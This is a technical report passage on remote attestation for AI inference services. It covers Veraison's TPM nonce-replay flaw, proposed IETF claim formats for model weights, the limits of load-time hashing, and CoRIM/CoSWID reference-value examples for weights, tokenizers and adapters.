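A nonce prevents replay only if the Verifier compares the nonce in the Evidence with the one it issued. Sokolov found that Veraison's TPM plug-in checked the signature and the register digest but not the nonce. Veraison still copied the session's nonce into the result, which made the result look fresh.

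If the operator of the example service relied on this plug-in, they could save a quote from a day when the advertised model was loaded, switch to a cheaper model, and answer later challenges with the saved quote. The results would stay affirming until someone changed the key or the reference value.

The evidence for the flaw in the unmodified plug-in comes mainly from its source code, where the nonce never appears. Sokolov states that the original run did not include a replay. Sokolov also read the code of other Veraison plug-ins. Those for PSA, CCA and SEV-SNP compare the nonce, but the one for Parsec with a TPM does not.

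Sokolov's fix adds one line to the plug-in that copies the nonce from the quote into the claims, where a policy can read it. It also adds a short Rego policy that compares this nonce with the session's nonce and changes the status to contraindicated if they differ. The policy first has to convert one of the nonces, because Veraison encodes them in two slightly different forms of base64.

With both parts in place, Sokolov submitted the same quote twice. The result was affirming in the quote's own session and contraindicated in a new session with a different nonce.

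Sokolov reported the problem to Veraison on June 28, 2026. On July 10, a contributor proposed a change that makes the nonce available as a claim and adds tests for replay, and a maintainer approved it. Sokolov does not report that the maintainers merged the change, and the change does not include the Rego policy. Anyone who uses Veraison with TPM Evidence should submit an old quote to their own installation to see whether it fails.

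As another safeguard, the EAR draft allows each appraisal to include the nonce that the Verifier found in the Evidence, in addition to the session's nonce. If the law firm chose the nonce itself, it could compare the two values without reading the TPM's format.

### Fetching reference values with CoSERV

In Sokolov's run, the publisher had to send the manifest to the Verifier. This becomes impractical when a system has parts from many suppliers, because each supplier would have to know every Verifier. *Concise Selector for Endorsements and Reference Values* (Howard, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a format, CoSERV, that a Verifier can use to request the endorsements and reference values it needs.

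A CoSERV query is a request for trust anchors, endorsed values or reference values. It can select them by environment, using much the same names as a CoMID tag, or by a manifest's identifier. For example, the law firm's Verifier could query a chip maker for all reference values for one class of processor.

The reply contains the original query along with the results. Producing a reply can take a lot of work, so servers between the two parties may store and reuse replies. If a server returned the reply to a different query, the Verifier would detect that the included query did not match its own.

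One company can also collect statements from many suppliers and answer queries on their behalf. Howard and colleagues call such a company an aggregator and describe two options that the Verifier can choose between in its query. With "shallow trust", the Verifier accepts the aggregator's combined answer. With "deep trust", it also gets the suppliers' original statements and can check the combined answer against them.

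An aggregator could be convenient for the example service, which needs values from a processor maker, a GPU maker, the inference server's developers and the model's developer. But with shallow trust, a mistake by the aggregator could make the wrong weights look correct. Deep trust would let the Verifier catch the mistake, as long as the model's developer had published its own statement.

Veraison's standard build includes a CoSERV service, and it is the only implementation that the CoSERV draft lists. Employees of Arm, AMD, Fujitsu and Alibaba Cloud helped write the draft, which suggests commercial interest but does not show that those companies answer CoSERV queries today. CoSERV is still a working draft, and the IETF posted draft 08 on October 30, 2026.

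### Other verifiers

Other verification software mostly uses its own formats. Trustee is the verifier of Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs containers in TEEs. Its Reference Value Provider Service stores values that someone else supplies. Each incoming message specifies its format, and a small module for that format, called an extractor, converts the contents into named values. The simplest format is a JSON list of names with their acceptable values. Trustee's policies, also written in Rego, look up the values by name. An extractor for CoRIM would fit this design, but it is unclear whether current releases have one.

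Nvidia has used different formats for different products. Its manifests for GPU drivers and firmware have been signed XML files based on SWID tags. Nvidia's hosted attestation service and its local verifier compare a GPU's measurements with these files. It is unclear whether either also accepts CoRIM.

Nvidia already produces CoRIMs for its networking products. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the company generates them with Veraison's Go libraries. As of July 2025, users needed a special compatibility version of cocli to work with them. Software that reads CoRIM can therefore fail to read a particular company's CoRIMs, at least while the draft keeps changing.

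Intel Trust Authority and Microsoft Azure Attestation are hosted verifiers. Their customers typically write the expected measurements of their own workloads into a policy instead of submitting a manifest. For the underlying platform, Intel publishes signed JSON files that show which firmware versions are up to date. Intel employees have drafted CoRIM profiles, but that does not show that Intel's service accepts CoRIMs from outsiders.

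Verifiers' output formats may converge sooner than their input formats. An individual IETF draft from July 2026 proposes an EAR profile for machines that combine Intel TDX with a confidential GPU, which is one possible setup for the example service. With a common result format, the law firm could switch verifiers without rewriting its software, even if each verifier took reference values in a different format.

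For now, a model developer who published only a CoRIM could not count on these other verifiers to read it. The developer or its customers might have to convert the digests into each verifier's format. If a customer copied the digests into a policy by hand, the Verifier would no longer receive the developer's signature, and the customer would have to keep the values up to date.

### Adding a scheme for AI claims

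Veraison has no published plug-in for AI models or agents. Its existing design suggests what a developer would have to write:

- a parser for Evidence that includes claims about a model, such as the digests of its weight files
- a decoder for the manifests, and probably a CoRIM profile that specifies how to name a model and its files
- a rule for building lookup keys
- code that compares the claims with the reference values and checks the nonce
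- a rule for turning each outcome into EAR ratings

Sokolov's experiment used the identifier of a single machine as the lookup key. That works for finding a signing key, which belongs to one TPM, but a model may run on thousands of servers. The plug-in should look up the weights' reference values by model and the signing key by machine, so the model's developer does not have to publish the same digests for every server.

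The comparison code must also handle incomplete Evidence. If a server reported only 29 of its 30 weight files, a plug-in that checked only the reported files would find no errors. The plug-in has to go through the manifest's list and look for each file in the Evidence.

Veraison builds its plug-ins into the container images, so to install one, an administrator has to rebuild and redeploy the services, not just restart them. Sokolov found that an ordinary rebuild could reuse the old plug-in and recommends a clean rebuild. A company that uses a hosted verifier would have to persuade its provider to install the plug-in.

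A Rego policy could be a quicker solution if an existing plug-in extracted the model's digests as claims. The policy could contain the 30 expected digests and reject any server that reported different ones. This would be enough for a trial with one model. But the digests would have the authority of the Verifier Owner rather than the model's developer, and someone would have to edit the policy for every new release.

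## How measurements of models and agents reach the evidence

A reference value for a model has no effect unless an Attesting Environment reports a claim that the Verifier can compare with it. Suppose the model's developer publishes digests for the 30 weight files of the example service, but the service's Evidence covers only the firmware and the operating system. The Verifier then has nothing to compare with the digests, and the law firm learns nothing about the model. Whoever builds the service therefore determines which reference values its customers can use.

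### From the processor to the weight files

Assume that the confidential virtual machine in the example runs on Intel TDX. Each layer can measure the next one before starting it:

1. The processor measures the TDX module, which is the Intel software that manages isolated virtual machines.
2. The TDX module measures the initial contents of the virtual machine, mainly its firmware, and keeps the result in a register called MRTD.
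3. The firmware measures its settings, the boot loader and the operating system kernel, and adds the results to the runtime registers RTMR0 and RTMR1.
4. The operating system measures the programs it starts, including the inference server, and adds them to RTMR2.
5. The loader, which is the part of the inference server that reads the model, hashes the weight files and the tokenizer and adds them to RTMR3.

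On request, the machine produces a quote, a signed structure that contains all these registers and 64 bytes that the machine can fill with other data, such as a nonce.

The hardware does not enforce the last two steps. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) describes it as common for the guest system's runtime to write to RTMR2 and the workload to write to RTMR3, but treats both registers as optional. An operator who skips step 5 still gets a valid quote from genuine hardware.

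TEE attestation, as usually described, also doesn't cover the model's weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) defines an attestation as the hardware's signature over a nonce and a hash of the code. Under that definition, an inference server with the right hash could still load any compatible model from its disk. Duddu and He propose a system in which parties who distrust each other run a generative model over their combined private data, for instance to find patterns shared by two banks' lists of suspicious accounts. They add attestations for the system's operations on each party's data and queries, and reduce the overhead by batching and by spreading it over many uses.

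The loader has to hash the model only once per start. At 2 gigabytes per second, roughly the speed of one processor core with built-in SHA-256 instructions, hashing the example's 141 gigabytes would take about 70 seconds. Several cores could hash different files at once, and disk speed would then probably be the limit. A minute's delay at startup matters little for a service that runs for weeks, but hashing all the weights again for every request would make the service unusable.

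#### Extending a register

Software extends a TDX runtime register in the same way as a TPM register. TDX uses SHA-384, so each register holds 48 bytes, while the SHA-256 digests that model-sharing sites publish are 32 bytes long. The loader can therefore write a short record with a file's name and SHA-256 digest, hash that record with SHA-384, and extend the register with the result.

The order of the files affects the final value, so a loader that reads several in parallel could produce a different value at each start. It can avoid this by always recording the files in the same order.

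The loader can also keep an event log, a list of all the records. The Verifier repeats the calculation from the log and checks that the result equals the register in the quote. It can then compare each file's digest with a separate reference value. The log doesn't need its own signature because any change to it would change the calculated result.

The register keeps its history until the virtual machine restarts. If the operator loads the advertised model in March and a cheaper one in June without a restart, the log lists both, provided the loader recorded them. The Verifier can tell that the machine loaded a second model, but not which model answered a particular request.

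#### Signing a claim

The loader can instead create a signing key inside the virtual machine and sign a list of digests. The Verifier then needs proof that the key belongs to that machine. In Tsyrulnikov's construction for TDX, the machine hashes the public key with a nonce and some other values, and puts the hash in the 64 free bytes of the quote. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, another kind of TEE, the public key itself can go into a field that the hardware signs.

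A signed claim is easier to read than a register because the Verifier does not have to replay a log, but it offers less protection if an attacker takes over the inference server after startup. The attacker may be able to use the signing key to sign a false list, but cannot remove the original weight digests from the register. A careful design could use both, with the register as a check on the signed list.

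### What the GPU reports

The GPU in the example service produces its own Evidence, which covers the GPU's hardware and firmware but not the model. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (2026) lists the claims that a Verifier would pass on about such a machine. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia wrote the profile for TDX virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

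In this profile, Nvidia's verifier checks the signature on the GPU's measurements, fetches Nvidia's manifests and compares the two. It reports the environments from the Evidence in three lists:

- **Matched:** the reference values in a CoRIM fit the Evidence.
- **Unmatched:** no CoRIM contains the environment.
- **Mismatched:** a CoRIM contains the environment, but its reference values do not fit.

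This is the clearest use of CoRIM in the current proposals for AI systems. The draft's sample result shows manifests for the GPU driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. The matched list contains the hardware configuration and a firmware component called FSP. The unmatched list contains some of the chip's microcode and its fuses, which are permanent settings.

None of the profile's claims covers model weights or anything else that a program puts in GPU memory, so the same GPU could load a different model without changing any firmware value in its Evidence. The weight digests have to come from the virtual machine, where the loader reads the files before sending them to the GPU. The GPU's Evidence helps show that the weights and the customer's data go to genuine hardware in the right mode.

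For this to work, the Verifier must also know that the GPU belongs to the same machine as the loader. Otherwise an operator could combine a good virtual machine with Evidence from a good GPU elsewhere. An optional field in the profile reports whether all the components are provably bound to each other. Its value can be "true", "false" or "unknown", and the law firm should require "true".

The profile assumes that the set of components never changes after setup and that GPUs do not exchange confidential data over direct links such as Nvidia's NVLink. The second assumption makes large models harder to run. The example model does not fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a typical H100, and if the operator splits it over two, the GPUs have to exchange intermediate results. The operator could route these results through the virtual machine, which is slower, or use a GPU with more memory.

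The sample result is another reason for the law firm to read more than the overall status. Kostal and colleagues give the whole system the status "affirming", even though two GPU environments are unmatched and the Intel platform's firmware level is "OutOfDate", with two security advisories. Although this is only an example, a Verifier that followed Tsyrulnikov's rules for production use would have to reject the same platform.

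The profile has no claim for weights, but its results can include the four TDX runtime registers. If the loader measured the weights into RTMR3, a Relying Party that knew the register's expected value could compare it with the reported one. The profile does not require the Verifier to make this comparison.

### Proposed claims for models and agents

Several proposals define claims for the parts of an AI service that ordinary platform Evidence omits. The proposals differ in what they describe, who signs the claims and whether they mention reference values.

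#### The EAT profile for agents

*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes thirteen claims, two of them only for mobile networks. Messous works for Huawei, and the draft is an individual proposal. Version 01 dates from February 2026 and was set to expire on August 27.

The central claim is a digest of the model's weights and architecture, accompanied by the model's name as a URN, a standard permanent identifier. Another digest covers the model's computational graph, the sequence of calculations without the weights. Other claims cover the agent's input policy, data retention, owner and capabilities, and the network addresses it may call. The agent can also point to a software bill of materials, a list of the software it depends on.

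The system prompt, tool definitions and tokenizer have no claims of their own, though Messous mentions prompts and tools as possible additions. The draft also does not explain how to turn 30 weight files into the one "canonical serialization" that the digest is supposed to cover, so two programs could hash the same model differently and report different values.

Some of the claims describe facts that no loader can measure from the weight files, such as the identity of the training dataset, the regions it came from and the strength of the privacy protection used in training. In RATS terms, these claims fit better in an endorsement from the model's developer, which a Verifier could apply once the weights matched.

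The profile represents complicated agents with nested entries. A platform's token can contain entries for two agents, and an agent's entry can list an orchestrating language model and a separate vision model, each with its own name and digest. A lead Verifier checks the hardware's signature and can pass other parts of the token to specialized Verifiers. If any part fails, the Verifier must reject the entire token unless its policy permits partial trust.

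The draft is less clear about who vouches for the digest. In one passage, the TEE measures the model, so a trusted layer below the agent reports the value. In a diagram, however, the AI operator signs the part of the token that contains the digest. If the operator signed with its ordinary key, the law firm would still be relying on the operator's own promise. The signature would be stronger evidence if the key existed only inside the attested virtual machine. The draft's sections on security and privacy are still empty.

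#### Attested Inference Receipts

An Attested Inference Receipt (AIR) covers one request to one model. The inference server creates it after answering and signs it with a key from inside the TEE. Version 02 of the individual draft dates from July 5, 2026. A typical receipt takes up less than a kilobyte and has sixteen mandatory claims:

- the model's name, version and SHA-256 digest
- digests of the request and the response
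- a digest of the platform's attestation document, such as a TDX quote
- a copy of the platform's measurement registers
- the issuer, the time, a unique identifier and the profile
- the policy version, a sequence number, the running time, the memory used and whether the server is in production or evaluation mode

Two optional claims give a nonce from the party that checks the receipt and the method the server used to calculate the model digest. The server can calculate the digest from a single file, from several files joined in the order of their names, or from a manifest that lists a hash for each file. Only the manifest method explicitly allows for tokenizer and configuration files. A customer can compare the digest with a published one only if both digests were calculated by the same method.

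According to Tsyrulnikov, a customer can verify the receipt's signature and claims with ordinary software, but this shows only that the holder of some key made a consistent statement. To trust that a particular TEE produced the receipt, the customer or a Verifier must obtain the full quote and check that it contains the receipt's signing key. The registers in the receipt must match those in the quote, and the Verifier must also compare them with reference values.

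This last step matters because a receipt may omit RTMR2 and RTMR3, the registers most likely to identify the inference server and the model. If the law firm wants proof of the workload, its policy has to reject receipts without them.

AIR covers only Nitro Enclaves and TDX, not GPUs. A server with an H100 can issue receipts, but nobody may present them as proof that the GPU was in a protected mode. Tsyrulnikov suggests that a later version could include the GPU through an EAT profile for devices assigned to a virtual machine. The RATS group posted the first version of its own profile for such devices on October 30, 2026. AIR receipts contain no identifiers for reference values or endorsements. The draft leaves both to the Verifier and does not specify CoRIM or any other format for them.

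#### Model loading, results and general components

The IETF lists two newer individual drafts on this subject, neither of which the RATS group has adopted. *Attestation of AI Inference Model Admission and Runtime Binding Using RATS*, version 01 of November 25, 2026, covers the step at which a service accepts a model and ties it to the running system. *Evidence for AI Inference Execution and Result Binding Using RATS*, version 00 of November 26, covers individual results, as AIR does.

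A more general option is the EAT measured component, a format from the RATS group for describing one measured part of a system. It can hold the part's name and version, a digest, and the authority responsible for the part. The format is not specific to AI, so each weight file or tokenizer could be a component. As of July 5, Tsyrulnikov avoided it because it was not yet an RFC. In late November the format was no longer among the group's active drafts, and it may be one of two RFCs that the group published in July.

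The table below compares the four formats.

| | Agent profile | AIR | TDX and GPU profile | Measured component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of message | Evidence | Evidence | Attestation Result | Part of Evidence |
| Latest version found | 01, February 2026 | 02, July 5, 2026 | 02, July 19, 2026 | Possibly an RFC since July 2026 |
| Standing | Individual draft | Individual draft | Individual draft | RATS group document |
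| Model name | URN | Free text and version | None | Component name and version |
| Weights | One digest, choice of algorithm | One SHA-256 digest | None | A digest for each component |
| Tokenizer | No separate claim | Only in the manifest method | None | Possible as a component |
| Requests and replies | Digest of the input policy | Digest of each | None | None |
| GPU | None | Excluded | Firmware, configuration and certificates | Possible as a component |
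| Reference values | Endorsements for hosted models; no CoRIM | Left to the Verifier | CoRIMs for the GPU | No particular source required |

A combination would work best for the example service. Measured components could report the 30 weight files and the tokenizer at startup, AIR receipts could link individual replies to the model, and the TDX and GPU profile could report the condition of the hardware. No published document explains how to combine the three.

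### What a hash at load time leaves open

A digest in the Evidence shows what the loader hashed, but the model that answers the law firm can still differ from what was hashed in several ways.

One weakness is that a file can change between being hashed and being used. Inference servers often map weight files into memory, which lets the operating system drop parts of a file and read them from disk again. An operator who controls the disk could supply the correct bytes for the hash and different bytes afterward. To prevent this, the loader can copy each part of the file into protected memory, hash that copy and send the same copy to the GPU. Another option is dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each disk block against a tree of hashes whenever the system reads it. If the boot measurements include the top hash of that tree, they cover the entire disk.

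An inference server may change the model while loading it, even if the files are correct. Some servers, including vLLM, can convert 16-bit weights to 8-bit at startup. All 30 file digests would still match, but the customer would get a quantized model. Some servers can also add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behavior, while running. The loader therefore has to measure the server's settings and every adapter as well as the original files.

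Checking the weights again later is difficult because servers often split, merge or convert them to suit the GPU, so the bytes in GPU memory no longer match the published files. The loader could hash the weights in GPU memory right after startup and compare later hashes with that one. CoRIM allows for this by including run-time integrity checks among the things a measurement can describe. However, the program that repeats the check would probably run in the same virtual machine as the server, so an attacker who controlled that machine could report the old hash.

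All of this depends on the loader accurately reporting what it loads, just as Sokolov's action records depend on the software that writes them. Tsyrulnikov warns that a model digest in a receipt does not prove that the server loaded or ran that model. A modified loader could hash the advertised model, record its digests and then run a cheaper one. The Verifier can detect the modification only if an earlier layer measured the loader and somebody supplied a reference value for it. The Verifier should therefore confirm the inference server's measurement before relying on the model's digests.

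A matching measurement shows that the loader is the expected program, not that the program works correctly. If the loader's source code is public and can be rebuilt by others, they can check how it hashes the files and confirm that the measurement belongs to that code. Otherwise the law firm has to trust the loader's developers.

The load-time hash does not cover data that arrives after startup. An agent may read search results, database entries and web pages, any of which can change what it does next. A digest could record which page the agent read, but nobody could publish a reference value for it in advance, as is also the case for an agent's action records.

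An AIR receipt contains digests of the request and the response, which the client can compare with hashes of its own copies in a later dispute. Tsyrulnikov notes that the two digests do not prove that the model produced that response to that request. The server also decides what counts as the request, so its digest may cover different bytes from the ones the model processed. The platform's quote usually dates from startup, so the receipt shows only that a key from the attested server signed it.

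An agent may also use a remote model through another company's interface, in which case its own machine has no weights to hash. Messous suggests that the Evidence should name the model, so that the Verifier can look for an endorsement from the model's provider. This tells the law firm which model the agent is meant to call, but the firm would also need Evidence from the provider's service to learn which model actually answered.

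### Converting the claims for comparison

A Verifier cannot compare these claims with a CoRIM until it has converted them into entries in the Appraisal Claims Set. Suppose the loader has recorded the seventh weight file in a register and an event log. The Verifier would have to do the following:

1. It checks the signature and nonce in the quote, and replays the log to confirm that it produces the reported register value.
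2. It creates an entry of the Evidence type and names the environment in the same way as the manifest does.
3. It adds an element for the file, with a measurement key such as the file's path.
4. It puts the file's digest and the hash algorithm in the digests field.
5. It records the authority for the claim.

If the Verifier compared only the final register value, it could skip the log, but it could not tell which file had changed.

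Beaney and colleagues' profile already provides some of the rules for registers on Intel hardware, because it covers both Evidence and the CoRIM values that should match it. The May 28, 2026 version was due to expire on November 29. Nvidia's GPUs use DICE certificates, and *Evidence Transformations* defines a conversion for this format, among others. Kostal and colleagues' profile has a field for whether the measurements in those certificates agree with a CoRIM.

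Version 02 of *Evidence Transformations* does not yet have rules for converting the AI claims in the agent profile or AIR. The IETF posted version 03 on October 30, 2026. Anyone who writes a conversion for the agent profile will run into several problems.

The agent profile and CoRIM number hash algorithms differently. The profile uses the COSE registry, where SHA-256 is -16, while CoRIM uses another registry, where SHA-256 is 1. If the Verifier copied the number unchanged, it would find no shared algorithm and the comparison would fail. The profile also gives -44 as the number for SHA-384, but -44 means SHA-512 in the COSE registry, so software that followed the registry would misread the profile's examples.

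The agent profile reports the addresses an agent may call as a list, while CoRIM's general text field holds one string. The converter could create a separate element for each address. But a CoRIM comparison ignores extra elements in the Evidence, so a manifest that listed two permitted addresses would also match an agent permitted to call a third. A digest of the complete list would avoid this, as long as everyone wrote the list in the same order and format.

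AIR receipts are somewhat simpler to convert. The model digest always uses SHA-256, so the converter only has to add the algorithm's number. It should also keep the method used to calculate the digest, for instance in the measurement key, so that people can tell a changed model from the same model hashed differently. The copied platform registers could go into CoRIM's field for integrity registers, but only after the Verifier has checked them against the quote, because until then the inference server's claim is the only support for their values.

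The authority is harder to fill in. If an AIR server creates a new signing key at each start, no Endorser can name that key in advance. The hardware maker's key is known beforehand, but it signs the quote, not the list of weights. If the Verifier recorded the weight digests under the hardware maker's authority, an endorsement that accepted any claim from genuine Intel hardware could apply to a false digest from a malicious loader. Recording the server's own key would be safer, provided the policy separately checks that the quote contains that key and that the server's code matches its reference values.

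The loader's developers could avoid most of this work by having the loader report the files as Concise Evidence, which the Verifier can copy almost unchanged. The loader and the manifest would still have to use the same names for the environment and the files.

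## Writing reference values for model weights and tokenizers

The developer of the example service's model has 30 weight files and a tokenizer, and wants any customer's Verifier to recognize them. Without a CoRIM profile for AI models, the developer has to use the basic format, which allows a single digest for the whole set of weight files, a CoMID measurement for each file, or a CoSWID tag that lists the files.

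The fragments below are illustrations with shortened digests, an invented developer ("models.example") and an invented model ("Example-70B"). They use a vendor and model name because these are easier to read, though a class ID would be preferable in a real manifest.

### A single digest for all the weight files

The developer hashes each file, writes the digests and file names in a list sorted by name, and then hashes the list. For weights in safetensors, a common file format for models, one Linux command does all of this:

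```
sha256sum model-*.safetensors | sha256sum
```

The list has 30 lines of 99 bytes each, or 2,970 bytes in total. Its digest goes into a reference value triple:

```
/ illustration: one digest for the whole set /
[
  { 0: { 1: "models.example",                / vendor /
         2: "Example-70B" } },               / model /
  [ {
      0: "weights-list-v1",                  / measurement key /
      1: { 2: [ [ 1, h'c41d...90fe' ] ] }    / SHA-256 of the list /
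  } ]
]
```

The number 1 stands for SHA-256. The measurement key "weights-list-v1" could refer to published instructions for building the list, which the loader has to follow exactly. For instance, if the file numbers had no leading zeros, a program that sorts names as text would put file 10 before file 2, while one that sorts by number would put file 2 first. The two programs would then produce different digests for the same model.

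If the digest does not match, the Verifier needs the loader's event log to find out whether the operator replaced the whole model or a download error damaged one file.

### One measurement for each file

```
/ illustration: one measurement per file /
[
  { 0: { 1: "models.example", 2: "Example-70B" } },
  [
    { 0: "model-00001-of-00030.safetensors",
      1: { 2: [ [ 1, h'5b07...a2c4' ] ] } },
    / 28 more files /
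    { 0: "model-00030-of-00030.safetensors",
      1: { 2: [ [ 1, h'e19c...337b' ] ] } }
  ]
]
```

All 30 measurements are in one triple, so a server that reports only 29 of the files does not match. The draft's algorithm records no partial match, but anyone with both the manifest and the Evidence can find the file that differs.

A separate triple for each file would be risky. Developers often fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose), and two fine-tuned versions of the same model usually have files with the same names and dimensions. A server could load some files from each version. If the developer had published triples for every file of both versions, each file in the mixture would match, even though nobody had tested the resulting model.

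The measurement keys have to match byte for byte. If the loader reports "./model-00001-of-00030.safetensors" and the reference value omits the leading "./", the comparison fails, so the developer has to document how the loader should write file names.

The triple should also cover the model's configuration file, usually `config.json`. This file gives the number of layers and other settings that the inference server needs to interpret the weights. Changing a setting can alter the model's output even when all 30 weight files stay the same.

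A developer can publish the single digest and the list of files as two triples in the same CoMID. A loader that reports either form would then match one of the triples.

### A CoSWID payload

```
/ illustration: a CoSWID tag for the weights /
505(<< {
  0: "models.example/example-70b/1.0",     / tag identifier /
  12: 0,                                   / tag version /
  1: "Example-70B",                        / software name /
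  13: "1.0",                               / software version /
  2: { 31: "Example Models",               / entity /
       33: [ 1, 2 ] },                     / tag and software creator /
  6: {                                     / payload /
    17: [                                  / files /
      { 24: "model-00001-of-00030.safetensors",
        20: 4660000000,                    / size in bytes /
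        7: [ 1, h'5b07...a2c4' ] },        / SHA-256 /
      / 28 more files /
      { 24: "model-00030-of-00030.safetensors",
        20: 4660000000,
        7: [ 1, h'e19c...337b' ] }
    ]
  }
} >>)
```

A CoMID can point to this tag with a linking triple:

```
/ illustration: the link, in the triples section of a CoMID /
6: [ [ { 0: { 1: "models.example", 2: "Example-70B" } },
       [ "models.example/example-70b/1.0" ] ] ]
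```

A loader could compare the file sizes in the tag almost instantly and reject an incomplete download before it spends a minute on hashing.

The CoRIM draft has no step for comparing CoSWID hashes with Evidence, so the developer also needs a CoMID with the same digests. A short script could generate it from the payload by turning each file name into a measurement key, copying the hash and leaving out the size.

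### Manifest size and hashing time

Thirty SHA-256 digests take up 960 bytes, compared with about 140 gigabytes for the weights themselves. The file names and the CBOR structure add somewhat more:

| Encoding | Bytes that describe the weights |
|---|---|
| Single digest | 58 |
| CoMID measurement for each file | 2,280 |
| CoSWID entry for each file | 2,520 |

The environment's name, the identifiers and the signature add to this, but even the longest version is tiny compared with the model, so size is no reason to prefer the single digest.

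Hashing also takes the same time for all three, about 70 seconds on one processor core, because each begins by hashing every file. The tokenizer, at about 17 megabytes, adds less than a hundredth of a second. For an operator that restarts 1,000 servers, hashing takes about 19 core-hours in total.

Merging a model's weights into one file makes them slower to hash on a machine with many cores, because SHA-256 has to process a file from beginning to end. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a program for signing AI models, can hash a file in pieces, or shards. With one-gigabyte shards, the merged file would have 140 digests totaling 4,480 bytes, and eight cores could finish in about 9 seconds if the disk were fast enough. A CoMID could also list these digests and record each shard's position in the measurement key, but the loader would have to divide the file in the same way.

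### Matching weights with the right tokenizer

During training, a model learns to work with the token IDs that one tokenizer produces. With another tokenizer, it might mistake one word for another or fail to recognize where a message ends. The developer therefore needs to approve combinations of weights and tokenizers, not just individual files.

Suppose the developer offers three variants of the weights and two revisions of the tokenizer, T1 and T2. Release 1.1 of the model was the first to use T2.

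| Weights | With T1 | With T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Release 1.0, 16-bit | Intended | Not intended |
| Release 1.0, 8-bit | Intended | Not intended |
| Release 1.1, 16-bit | Not intended | Intended |

In the simplest case, a loader reports the weights and the tokenizer as two elements of one environment. Each acceptable state then needs its own reference value record, with one digest for the weights and one for the tokenizer. The developer would need 3 × 2 = 6 records to accept every combination, but only three to accept just the intended pairs. A server with any other pair would then match none of the three records.

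Ten model variants and five tokenizers would need 50 records if all combinations were acceptable. If a profile stored digests in the general bytes field, one record could list three digests for the weights and two for the tokenizer, but that record would accept all six pairs.

#### Separate environments

Some services run the tokenizer in a separate program, which may report it as its own environment. The tokenizer may also come from a different supplier. With two environments, the developer needs only 3 + 2 = 5 records, one for each variant and each revision. But these records match independently, so the Verifier corroborates all six pairs, including the three the developer did not intend. The same would happen if five records covered the weights and the tokenizer separately within one environment.

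A conditional endorsement can mark the intended pairs. The following one applies only if both digests are in the claims set:

```
/ illustration: endorsement of one tested pair /
10: [ [
  [                                          / conditions /
    [ { 0: { 1: "models.example", 2: "Example-70B weights" } },
      [ { 0: "weights-list-v1",
          1: { 2: [ [ 1, h'c41d...90fe' ] ] } } ] ],
    [ { 0: { 1: "models.example", 2: "Example-70B tokenizer" } },
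      [ { 0: "tokenizer.json",
          1: { 2: [ [ 1, h'77a0...1be8' ] ] } } ] ]
  ],
  [                                          / endorsement /
    [ { 0: { 1: "models.example", 2: "Example-70B weights" } },
      [ { 0: "tested-pair",
          1: { 11: "Release 1.0, 16-bit, with T1" } } ] ]
  ]
] ]
```

The endorsement uses field 11, which holds a name, because the general text field would require a profile. The developer would write three such endorsements, one for each intended pair. The table shows the result for two servers with the 16-bit weights of release 1.0.

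| In the claims set | Server with T1 | Server with T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's confirmation of the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's confirmation of the tokenizer | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's endorsement of the pair | Yes | No |

The Verifier Owner has to require the "tested-pair" element, with the developer's key as its authority, because the endorsement does not block the server with T2. A policy that only required confirmed weights and a confirmed tokenizer would accept both servers. The policy could omit the five reference values, since the endorsement's conditions already contain both digests, but when a pair fails, they help show whether the weights, the tokenizer or only the combination is wrong.

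#### Several models on one machine

Even this policy can fail if one machine runs several models. Suppose a server loads releases 1.0 and 1.1 but gives each the other's tokenizer. The claims set contains both sets of weights and both tokenizers, so it satisfies the conditions for both intended pairs even though neither model has the right tokenizer.

To prevent this, the loader can report each running model as one environment containing its weights and tokenizer, with a separate instance identifier for each model. The Verifier compares a reference value record with one entry in the claims set at a time, so it would not combine one model's weights with another's tokenizer. The manifest can still identify the environment by class alone, because the comparison ignores an instance identifier the manifest omits. The policy should then require a match for every running model.

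### The unlisted adapter

If an operator merges an adapter's weights into the weight files, the files' digests change and the comparison fails. But an operator can also load the adapter separately, which leaves the 30 files and their digests unchanged.

Suppose the loader reports the adapter as a 31st element, "adapters/house-style.safetensors", but the manifest lists only the 30 weight files. Under the comparison rules of Birkholz and colleagues, the Verifier ignores the extra element and confirms the base weights under the developer's authority, so the law firm can't tell from the result that an adapter was loaded.

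If the Verifier also copied every element of the matching entry, as the draft's processing rules require, the adapter's digest would carry the developer's authority too.

The developer can prevent this by making the list of adapters itself a required element. The loader would always report a digest of that list, even when the list is empty, and the reference value triple would include this measurement alongside the weights:

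```
/ illustration: no adapters allowed /
{ 0: "adapter-list",
  1: { 2: [ [ 1, h'e3b0c442...7852b855' ] ] } }
```

This is the SHA-256 digest of zero bytes. If an adapter were loaded, the list would no longer be empty and the digest would differ. A loader that left out the element would also fail. The method needs no profile, but the loader's developers have to support it.

Another option is a single digest for everything that affects the model, including adapters. The developer would then have to publish a separate digest for every combination it wants to allow.

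The Verifier Owner can also act alone by setting a policy that rejects any element in the model's environment that lacks a confirmed counterpart. This would catch unexpected files of any kind, not just adapters. The policy works only if the Verifier copies only the matching elements, so the Verifier Owner should test it by adding an unexpected file.

An operator might want to use an approved adapter, perhaps from another company. That company could publish a conditional endorsement whose conditions are the digests of the adapter and the base weights, and the policy could make an exception for adapters with this endorsement.

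All these measures depend on an honest loader, so the Verifier also has to check the loader's own measurement.

### Version numbers, flags and domain membership

#### Security version numbers

A minimum security version number can cover future firmware releases because each release usually includes the security fixes from earlier ones. A new release of an AI model, however, may resist one kind of manipulation better and another kind worse. A developer might also return to an older model because the new one gives poorer answers, but a security version number must never go down.

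It is also unclear where a model's security version number would come from. A device can check the vendor's signature on its firmware before reporting the firmware's security version, but weight files have no standard protected field for one. If the loader read the number from the file's header, an operator could set it to anything, and a manifest that required only a minimum of 2 would accept any model labeled 2 or higher.

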